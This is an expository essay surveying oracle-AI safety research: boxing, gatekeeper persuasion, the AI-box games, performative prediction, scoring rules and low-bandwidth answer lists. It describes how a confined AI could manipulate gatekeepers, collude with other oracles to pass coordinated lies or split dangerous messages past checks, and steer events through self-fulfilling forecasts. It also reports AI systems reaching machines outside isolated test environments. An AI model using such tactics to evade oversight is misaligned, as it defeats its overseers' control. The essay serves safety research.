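# Getting safe answers from a confined AI: oracle designs and the conditions for honest reporting

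## Why answers from a confined AI can be dangerous

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI whose only permitted effect on the world is the answers it gives to questions. It does not trade, run machinery or send messages to other computers, and people decide what to do with its answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, and *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, discusses the idea at length. A machine that could forecast epidemics or find proofs better than any human expert would be very valuable even if it could only answer questions, and it seems easier to control than one that acts on its own.

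The box is the physical and software confinement that makes the answer channel the only way out, for instance by keeping the computer in a locked room with no network connection. The reader is the person who sees the oracle's answer and may act on it.

Confining an AI raises two problems. The first is keeping it from reaching a network, copying itself or tampering with the hardware around it, which is a hard but familiar computer security problem. The second is keeping its answers from steering the reader, and stronger confinement does not help with that. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect confinement and observe that the AI can still affect the world through its answers. The reader can act on those answers with physical abilities, money and authority that the oracle lacks. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) adds that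 the answers may be hard to verify, so a user could unknowingly help carry out an intricate plan of the oracle's.

### The escape model

To study the danger in the answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a very small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. The process begins just after someone has asked a question. The oracle then picks one output from a list:

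o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e

The outputs o₁ to oₙ end the episode and earn some ordinary reward, such as one for accuracy. The output e leads to the oracle's release, which earns the maximum reward, strictly more than any other output earns. An oracle that maximises reward therefore picks e. Raising the reward for good answers doesn't change this, because in this model release always earns more than a good answer.

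The derivation takes one line, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Newcomers are most likely to doubt that there is an output e that would lead to the oracle's release. It could be an argument, a bribe, a threat, or the blueprint of a useful device whose construction leads to the oracle's release a year later. Such an output is more likely to exist if the box allows long answers. A yes-or-no channel has two possible outputs, while a page of free text has more than anyone could examine. The oracle must also be able to find e, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it can because they treat it as arbitrarily intelligent.

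The claim that release is worth more to the oracle than anything else is also an assumption. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theoretical argument that would support it. According to this argument, a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect itself and seek power whatever its final goal, because both are useful for almost any goal. The argument would not apply to a system without goals, and some later designs are attempts to build one.

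Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how powerful AI systems will become and when, how easily answers can manipulate people, and what precautions users will take, and they know none of this. They don't need these estimates if they assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle determined to escape, because a design that withstands it should also withstand a weaker one. However, the model doesn't show how likely an escape is, and a design that fails in it might work well with the systems people build. The model also covers only the harm that comes from an oracle's competence, so its list of outputs leaves out the ordinary errors a mediocre oracle can make.

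In this model, designers could try to fix the problem by giving the oracle no reward whenever someone reads its answer, which is the idea behind random erasure, or by removing e from the list.

### Three ways an answer can do harm

An answer can also do harm even if the AI stays confined. It matters how the harm happens, because a remedy for one kind may not prevent the others.

The most obvious mechanism is deliberate persuasion, where the oracle chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery, as well as answers with subtle effects that only later lead to the oracle's release. An oracle can persuade without saying anything false. For example, a true but selective account of five suppliers can lead someone to choose the wrong one.

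In 2017, how persuasive a machine could be was largely conjecture, but there are now some measurements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. The gap persisted after the experts had trained against the AI that beat them. The researchers attribute it to how much information the AI could bring up quickly, because coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message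 length.

These experiments measured the ability to persuade, not whether an oracle would have any motive to use it. Changing someone's mind about an issue is also probably easier than persuading a forewarned supervisor to break a rule. Still, it is no longer reasonable to assume that text alone has little power to influence people, and the result about message length gives some support to designs that keep answers short.

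A prediction can also change the outcome it is about, which researchers call performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples in *Performative Prediction*. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also makes clear, the term covers both predictions that fulfil themselves and predictions that defeat themselves.

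A prediction is a fixed point if it is still accurate after people react to it. Economists showed in the 1950s that at least one fixed point exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the prediction, but there may be several. In an example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's assumed response curve, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all accurate once published. If the newspaper prints 90 per cent instead of 10, a run becomes likely rather than unlikely, and the AI is still credited with an accurate forecast.

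A check on accuracy, the natural way to audit a forecaster, can therefore miss this harm. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it gives 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that one can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when they shape events, but that such predictions are not always desirable. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, so the doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines harm of this general kind from models that remain accurate.

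Requiring an accurate prediction can be enough to force an extreme answer. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a donor gives one pound more than whatever sum the forecaster names, up to a maximum of £2,000,000. The only accurate prediction is therefore £2,000,000. The post distinguishes a prediction that is true from one that is true even if people generally know of it. But someone who asks an oracle about future dangers hopes to prevent them, so, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, the useful predictions are those that turn out false because people heard them.

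Finally, an honest answer may be dangerous to act on, even when the oracle is not trying to manipulate the reader and its answer does not affect the facts it describes. A chemist might ask for a route to a nerve agent and get a correct one. An official might ask for the cheapest way to stop a river flooding a town and get a plan that works but ruins the farms downstream, which the question did not mention. The oracle may also be honestly mistaken. Bengio and colleagues propose building an honest predictor, but their safety result does not cover deliberate misuse by people or uncoordinated mistakes from lack of data or computing power. That boundary seems right, because incentives for honest reporting cannot remove a danger that lies in the correct answer itself. Whoever runs the oracle has to deal with that danger by other means, such as limits on who may ask and about what.

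### Paying a forecaster to report its belief

Most oracle designs have to reward the system for something, and accurate forecasting is the obvious choice. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, which gives the forecaster its highest expected reward for reporting what it believes, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

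Squared error gives a simple example. Suppose an oracle believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. Count rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and let the penalty be the square of the difference between the report and what happens. If the oracle reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it does not, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, for a belief p and a report r, the expected squared error is

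p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term measures how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot change. The second term is zero only when the report equals the forecaster's belief. Another strictly proper rule scores the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the negative of this score is the loss that developers use to train current large language models.

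The guarantee no longer holds when a forecast affects the event it predicts, as a forecast of share prices can but a forecast of rain cannot. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the predicted event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Without it, the forecaster partly controls the first term in the formula. That term is largest when p is one half and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so a forecaster whose reports affect events can improve its score by making those events more certain.

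*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which the true probability moves some fraction of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the fraction is one half and the original probability is 0.7. A report of 0.7 leaves the probability unchanged and has an expected squared error of 0.21. A report of 0.9 raises the true probability to 0.8, and the expected squared error falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1² = 0.17. The forecaster therefore scores better by exaggerating, even though the squared-error rule is meant to discourage exaggeration.

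Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways for a predictor to score well: learning, which fits the world as it is, and steering, which pushes the world towards a state that is easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that scoring oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive to influence events through their answers. Self-fulfilling prophecy can then become deliberate manipulation, even though nobody gave the oracle any goal beyond forecasting well. In the bank example, the forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are both accurate and have the same expected squared error of 0.09, so the scoring rule gives the oracle no reason to choose whichever is better for depositors.

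### Honesty, truthfulness and episodic reward

A scoring rule is meant to produce honest answers, which match what the system believes, rather than truthful ones, which match the facts. A system that faithfully reports a false belief is honest but not truthful. Tests of AI systems often fail to distinguish the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates them and found that larger language models were more accurate but no more honest. Most of the leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure.

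The definition of honesty assumes that a system has beliefs for its answers to match, an assumption Oesterheld and colleagues state openly. *Truthful AI* (2021) avoids this difficulty by counting falsehoods as AI "lies" if they are actively selected for, which depends on the process that produced the answers rather than on what the system believes. Bengio and colleagues require more than a match with belief. They consider an answer honest only if it is calibrated and non-strategic, meaning that no preference about the answer's effects influences it. By that standard, an oracle that picked the 90 per cent forecast because it preferred a bank run would be dishonest, even though the forecast is accurate.

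Another condition is episodic, or myopic, reward, which means that the oracle's reward depends only on the present question. The oracle then gains nothing from later events and has no reason to plan for later exchanges. Without this condition, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn, an oracle might give a series of outputs that are individually harmless but dangerous in combination. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* lists a related precaution, resetting the oracle after each question to prevent long-term social engineering. The reset works differently, by erasing the oracle's memory of earlier exchanges. Neither precaution is enough in the escape model, where one output during a single question secures the maximum reward.

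## A sealed machine with human gatekeepers: the 2012 oracle proposal

The most direct way to build an oracle is to seal a capable AI in a machine and let people question it by text. These people also act as gatekeepers, because only they can give the AI access to the outside world. *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, examines this arrangement and possible precautions, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, covers the same methods.

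The proposal is pessimistic about the gatekeepers. It compares a superintelligent oracle to a committee of extremely persuasive people who work together at high speed. Such an oracle could tempt even an altruistic gatekeeper by offering a world without poverty or disease. It could also supply brilliant technology with hidden flaws, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off.

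The companion paper argues that a good physical box is useful even if a determined oracle can talk its way out, because the box removes every other way out and people can add further precautions. It also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI different values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This argument has some force, but accuracy is a less complete specification than it seems. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent were both accurate, and people would certainly disagree about which one they wanted.

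### The physical box

As physical precautions, the builders put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and give it no robotic arms and little or no control over anything with moving parts. They can also bury the installation in a concrete bunker and surround it with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. The companion paper favors crude barriers over sophisticated ones because an oracle might hack an electronic lock but could not break through a wall.

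Most AI research takes place on ordinary computers, where confinement depends partly on software. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy searched a public database of security flaws for the main products that isolate a program from the rest of a computer. Researchers had discovered critical vulnerabilities in every product within the previous two years, and were still finding more. Disconnecting the machine from the internet doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring systems or its own hardware.

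Babcock and colleagues recommend combining several different kinds of barriers, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the whole system, and adding tripwires that detect escape attempts. They also warn that researchers will disable security measures that get in the way of their work. They see containment as a temporary measure that lets people study an AI safely until they can build one that doesn't need a box.

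In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI systems had reached computers outside test environments that were meant to be isolated. Designs that assume a perfect box therefore need separate evidence that the assumption holds.

### Limits on information

Even a perfect box leaves the answer channel open, so the proposal also limits the information that passes through it. The most useful limit is on the oracle's output. An oracle that can only reply "yes", "no" or "undetermined" needs much longer to manipulate anyone. Each of these answers carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, so 100 answers carry at most about 160 bits, roughly enough for 20 characters of ordinary text. A probability given to three figures has about a thousand possible values, or 10 bits, so 100 of them could carry about 125 characters.

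These limits restrict only hidden messages. An oracle could still manipulate people with the plain content of its answers, for example by answering "yes" whenever someone asks whether research that would help it is worth funding. Some designs extend these limits by restricting the oracle to a short list of answers.

The companion paper ranks resetting the oracle after each run as the next most useful precaution. The operators could also run it on a simulated computer inside another simulated computer, so that an oracle that broke out of the inner one would still be inside the outer one. The paper ranks limits on the oracle's input last. Any question reveals something about the people asking it and their world, and a superintelligence could infer far more from it than those people could. They would have no way to calculate how much they had revealed, so they could make serious mistakes without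 ever finding out.

### Testing and comparing answers

The gatekeepers could also try to catch the oracle lying. In one version, they ask only questions that people could answer given enough time, and then thoroughly test a random selection of the answers. They must choose which answers to test after the oracle has replied. The companion paper rules out special test questions because an oracle that recognises one may answer it differently.

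If the gatekeepers test 1,000 answers and find no lies, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the oracle lies in fewer than 0.3 per cent of its answers. That would be excellent for most purposes, but an oracle planning an escape may need only one lie. If it lies once in 100,000 answers, a random check of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of finding the lie. The restriction on questions also makes the oracle less useful, since it excludes the problems that people cannot solve, which are the ones where a superhuman oracle would help most.

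Another option is to put something valuable within the oracle's reach, forbid the oracle to touch it, and see whether it obeys. According to the companion paper, this test is important during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap.

A more promising check is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate with one another. A lie then succeeds only if they all tell the same one. If a question has 100 plausible false answers and three oracles each choose one at random, the chance that all three match is 1 in 10,000. An oracle that lies should therefore expect the others to expose it.

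Oracles may collude without communicating. Identical copies will tend to give the same answer, whether true or false. Even different oracles might work out which lie the others would choose, much as two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station. The proposal relies on the truth being an obvious meeting point, but a lie that benefits all the oracles may be another. The companion paper therefore recommends using different oracles with different motivations, each ignorant of the others' motivations. It describes this as a rare case in which limiting the oracles' input is useful.

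It isn't clear how much giving oracles different motivations would discourage them from cooperating. If almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek power, as in the argument that Bengio and colleagues summarise, oracles with very different goals might all have reason to seek release. But releasing one oracle need not benefit the rest, so their interests may overlap less than this suggests. A zero-sum reward, under which one oracle gains only what another loses, discourages cooperation more directly.

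Comparing oracles' answers also conflicts with limiting their output. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie about it will agree. The check works best when many false answers are possible, which requires a channel wide enough to carry other kinds of manipulation.

### What the oracle wants

According to the companion paper, the largest improvements are likely to come from controlling the oracle's motivation. An oracle that wanted only to stay in its box and answer truthfully would need few other precautions. But it is difficult to specify such a motivation and to check that the oracle has it.

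Even a simple rule, such as forbidding the oracle to copy itself, requires the programmers to define "itself" precisely enough for a computer to apply. The definition must cover slightly modified code, different code that behaves the same way, and groups of programs that behave like the oracle only when run together. Rules about time raise similar problems, because an oracle that can redefine its own chronology can change the meaning of any rule that mentions a duration.

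The programmers could instead reward the oracle for good behaviour and let it learn what they want. This is much easier than writing out a complete goal as an explicit mathematical function, but what the oracle had learned would be much harder to check.

Each precaution has gaps, so the proposal combines many precautions. This would work best if they failed independently, but the gatekeepers operate most of them. An oracle that persuades its gatekeepers can get them to widen the channel, skip the tests and open the bunker, so the design depends heavily on how well the gatekeepers resist persuasion.

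### The AI-box games

The best-known attempt to find out is a series of informal role-playing games by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute. He played a confined AI, and someone who believed a box would be safe played the gatekeeper. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum. According to Yudkowsky, the first two gatekeepers were Nathan Russell, in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean, that July for $20.

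Both let him out. Yudkowsky wrote soon afterwards that the second game had taken about four hours. He played three more games after people began to offer him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped. His record is three wins in five games, which the companion paper cites as evidence that people can argue their way out of a box.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and must persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but may refuse for any reason or none. The AI player decides the results of any test within the story, so if the player claims to have supplied a cure for cancer, the cure works.

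The games are weak evidence, mainly because the players never published what they said. Yudkowsky explained that readers of a transcript would tell themselves they wouldn't have been convinced. That may be true, but without the transcripts nobody can tell whether he won with an argument that would work on a real gatekeeper or with one that worked only because it was a game, where a player who releases the AI loses a few dollars and harms nobody.

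The players also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them. These people may have been unusually stubborn or unusually interested in his ideas, and they were not a sample of the staff who would guard a real system. Five games would be too few for a precise result even if the players had been typical. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

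Other people have since played, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. In the discussion under *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, one commenter claims never to have lost as gatekeeper, and another suggests meeting every argument with the same refusal and accepting two hours of boredom. This would probably win the game, but it would be a poor way to use an oracle, because people build oracles to read their answers and act on them.

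In some respects the game is harder for the AI than real life would be. A human played the AI, had only a few hours, and could win only by open persuasion. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint of a dangerous machine has not lost, whereas in the escape model such a blueprint counts as a way out. The games provide some evidence that a resolute person can give in to text alone, but they can't show how often this would happen.

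### Trials against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues, provides much better evidence about persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

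The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

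Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Their results improved by 1.0 point, which was too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. No individual persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

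The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

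In a final study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. In the opinion studies, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months.

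The main limitation for an oracle's designers is that the experts in these trials were the persuaders, while the listeners were survey participants with little at stake. Nobody trained the listeners to resist, gave them a rule to uphold or warned them that their partner might be dangerous, so the size of the effects cannot be carried over to professional gatekeepers. The effects faded over time, which is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion but matters less if an AI needs a gatekeeper to give in only once.

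Some of the findings are still relevant to gatekeepers. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, so initial opposition gave little protection. The participants' failure to notice false claims is more worrying, because gatekeepers are supposed to notice them. Keeping answers short and slow would give only limited protection, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. A closer test would run for weeks and use trained gatekeepers who knew they were talking to an AI and faced a real penalty for breaking the rules.

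### Could a program guard the box?

If people are unreliable gatekeepers, a designer might prefer a program that inspects the AI and stops it whenever it would cause harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such program can work in every case. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program and input.

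Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D). It always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running program R on input D would harm people. Now take any program T with any input I, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. run T on the input I, in isolation
2. carry out an action that harms people

The first step is harmless because T has no contact with the outside world, and the new program reaches the second step only if T stops on I. The new program therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I. Applying the checker to it would reveal whether T stops on I. Since T and I can be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

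Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program and perform at least one harmful action. They define a containment program as one that lets the machine run exactly when it would do no harm. This requires the perfect checker, so they conclude that containment is impossible in principle.

The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. A designer needs only one system that can be shown to be safe, not a test that works for every system. It is easy to prove that a program that prints the number 7 and stops is harmless, even though no checker can judge every program. Designers can also write a system with a safety proof in mind. An imperfect checker can still be useful if it approves only the programs it can prove harmless. It will reject many safe programs, but it won't approve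 a harmful one.

A time limit weakens the argument further. If the box cuts the power after an hour, it only matters whether the program reaches its harmful step within that hour. In the proof's simple setting, running an isolated copy for the same number of steps shows whether it does.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss part of this reply, accepting that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors, an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input, which would put it beyond these methods. This is a plausible judgement about what a useful superintelligence would need, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. An oracle's designers could accept a narrower system, with fewer inputs and simpler answers, to get a proof.

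Even so, the reply shows only that such a proof might exist. To write one, a designer would have to define harm mathematically. This is easy in the theorem, where harm is a single labelled action. But an oracle does harm through a person who reads its answer and acts on it, and nobody has a mathematical description of how people react to text. The task is easier if the oracle can only choose among answers that people have examined beforehand, or if a simple program can check the answer before anyone reads it.

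## Limiting what the oracle can say: short answer lists and machine-checked proofs

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from their escape model and remove e, the output that leads to the oracle's release, which leaves only this list:

L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ}

The design doesn't change the oracle's goals, so the oracle would still choose e if it could. Safety therefore depends entirely on keeping dangerous answers off the list.

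If an oracle has few possible answers, people can examine each one in advance. At a minute per answer, 1,024 answers take about 17 hours, but a million take almost two years of non-stop work. For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allowing only messages shorter than K. This way, nobody has to read every possible message beforehand, and the oracle can give answers that its operators didn't think of.

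However, nobody knows how to calculate K, so a cautious operator has to set it very low. Armstrong and O'Rourke use five bits in one example, which is enough to choose one of 32 messages, or roughly a single letter of the alphabet. Even a short answer can be dangerous, because its meaning depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless as a reply to "Will it rain tomorrow?" but could be the output e if the question is "Should we connect you to the internet?" People therefore have to judge the list of allowed answers together with the question.

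### Rewarding a choice from the list

The list sets out the possible answers, and the reward determines which of them is best. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the operators want to know which stock will perform best over the next week. The oracle names a stock o, the operators act on the answer, and at the end of the week they rank all the stocks. If r(o) is the rank of the chosen stock, with 1 for the best, the reward is

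R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of stocks. With 11 stocks, the best one earns (11 − 1)/10 = 1, the second earns 0.9, and the worst earns 0.

This reward doesn't always lead the oracle to name the stock most likely to come first. Suppose the most likely winner has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first and otherwise finishes last, while another stock is certain to finish third. The volatile stock has an expected reward of 0.4 and the steady one earns 0.8, so the oracle names the steady one. An operator who wants the most likely winner should set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for any other.

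Some questions have no obvious measure of success. Suppose a funder wants to know which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. If it funds only the project the oracle names, it has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding another project, chosen at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

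Suppose three projects would score 9, 6 and 3 on the funder's scale. If the oracle names the best one, the random project, drawn from the other two, scores 4.5 on average, so the expected reward is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. Naming the middle project earns 6 − 6 = 0 on average, and naming the worst earns 3 − 7.5 = −4.5. The oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by naming the best project. Subtracting one score from the other also cancels out anything that affects both projects equally, such as lenient judges.

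The judges' scores can be entirely subjective. Armstrong and O'Rourke see this as an advantage, because people can then ask for qualities they would recognise but can't define, and a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they want. But such an oracle is predicting the judges' opinions, which may differ from the real value of the research. The judges may also favour a project if they know the oracle chose it, so it would be sensible not to tell them. If a project takes ten years to show results, the operators can't score the answer until then, and the answer can affect a great deal in the meantime.

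### Questions whose best answer survives being heard

People see every answer a low-bandwidth oracle gives, so an answer can change the outcome it predicts. The safest questions are those whose correct answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it. For example, someone could ask which of four asteroids will pass closest to Earth next year.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow a wider class of questions, which they call top answer preserving. To define it, they add a blank answer ∅ to the list, which means that the oracle gives no output. Writing E for expected value, a question is top answer preserving if

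argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where argmax picks out the answer o′ in L with the highest value. The left side assumes that the oracle stays silent and asks which answer would have earned the most. The right side lets people hear each answer and react to it before the operators score it. The same answer must come out on top in both cases.

The stock question can pass or fail this test. Suppose three companies' shares would rise by 8, 5 and 1 per cent if the oracle said nothing, and investors buy whichever stock it names. The table shows how much each stock rises if the oracle names it, first if the buying adds 2 percentage points and then if it adds 10.

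| Stock named | Rise if the oracle is silent | Rise with 2 extra points | Reward | Rise with 10 extra points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 10% | 1 | 18% | 1 |
| B | 5% | 7% | 0.5 | 15% | 1 |
| C | 1% | 3% | 0 | 11% | 1 |

If the reaction is small, A remains the best answer, so the question passes even though the answer moves prices. If the reaction is large, whichever stock the oracle names will perform best that week, so all three answers earn the full reward and the question fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this the worst kind of question to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it.

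Questions about preventable disasters can fail for the opposite reason. Suppose an engineer asks which of ten bridges will collapse this year, and the authorities immediately close and repair whichever bridge the oracle names. That bridge won't collapse, so the oracle gets no reward for identifying the dangerous one.

It can be hard to tell whether a question passes, because the operators need to know both how people would react to each answer and which answer would have been best if nobody had heard any. They can't observe both cases for the same question. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because it earns a reward only when a random event hides its answer.

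### Splitting a long answer between two oracles

An operator who has set K very low will often want longer answers than the list allows. The operator could try to get them by dividing a question between several oracles, but Armstrong and O'Rourke show how this can go wrong.

Suppose the operators are confident that any five-bit message is safe, and their question has 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages that the operators consider safe, but together the oracles choose from 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and nobody has established that all of these pairs are safe.

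If one of these pairs would lead to the oracles' release, each oracle can send its half. They can do this without communicating, just as oracles can settle on the same lie. When the reader combines the halves, both oracles get a higher reward than they would have for the correct answer.

To prevent this, the operators check the first five bits, reward the oracle that supplied them and shut it down before they ask the other oracle for the rest. The first oracle's reward no longer depends on the complete message, so it has no reason to send half of a dangerous one.

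This works only if people can check half an answer by itself. Suppose that one of 1,024 computers in a data centre is faulty. The operators can ask one oracle which of 32 racks contains it, test that rack, and then ask a second oracle which of the rack's 32 computers is faulty. They couldn't do this to find the combination of a safe with 1,024 possible settings, because they can't test half of a combination. They would have to wait for the second oracle's answer before rewarding the first, which would give the oracles an opportunity to collude again.

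Even when the check is possible, the reader has already seen the first half of the message when the second arrives. The second oracle can therefore complete the message in 32 ways, and one of these might be dangerous. To rule this out, the operators have to be confident that any five-bit message is safe for a reader who knows the first half.

The same problem arises with a single oracle that collects rewards over many questions, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke require episodic reward.

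### How much harm can a yes or no do?

The most restricted low-bandwidth oracle answers a single question with "yes" or "no". Critics object that even this may be too much freedom.

One objection to short answer lists is that people can build any text out of yes-or-no answers. A computer program is a string of ones and zeros, so an oracle could dictate a 1,000-byte program by answering "Is the next bit a 1?" 8,000 times. An oracle with a long-term plan could give correct answers until people trusted it, then use later answers to lead them through the plan.

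Episodic reward is a good defence against this, because the oracle gains nothing from completing the plan. It doesn't stop a user who wants a dangerous program and asks for it bit by bit. But operators who insist on checking each answer before asking the next question would have difficulty, since they usually can't tell whether the first bit of a program is right until they have the rest.

A more serious objection is that a great deal can depend on even a short answer, because the number of bits measures only how many options the oracle has. Suppose a government asks whether a neighbouring country will attack this month. If the oracle says "no", the government does nothing, and the chance of an attack is 20 per cent. If it says "yes", the government mobilises its army, the neighbour panics, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. The oracle earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,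 so its expected reward is 0.8 for "no" and 0.9 for "yes". It therefore says "yes", even though that answer will probably start a war.

Episodic reward doesn't help here, because the attack comes before the operators score the answer. The oracle doesn't need to care about the war or anything that happens afterwards. The problem is that the question is not top answer preserving. If the oracle had said nothing, the chance of an attack would have stayed at 20 per cent, and "no" would have been the better answer.

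Episodic reward helps with the oracle that says "yes" to funding research that would benefit it, if the money arrives after the operators have scored its answer. The objection is strong when an answer can affect its own score, but much weaker otherwise.

An oracle with no motive to steer anyone can still be wrong, and a mistaken "yes" may do as much damage as a manipulative one. A list is fully safe only if people could tolerate the consequences of acting on any answer in it, including a wrong one. A doctor choosing among three reasonable treatments has such a list, but a government deciding whether to mobilise does not, even though its list is shorter.

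### Answers that a program can check

A short list of allowed answers excludes much of what a superhuman oracle could offer. Operators can allow longer answers if a simple program checks each one before anyone reads it.

Suppose an oracle is asked which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051. Finding them takes some work, but a program can easily confirm that 83 and 97 are prime and that their product is 8,051. If the oracle has to put the smaller number first, there is only one correct answer, so a correct reply cannot carry a hidden message.

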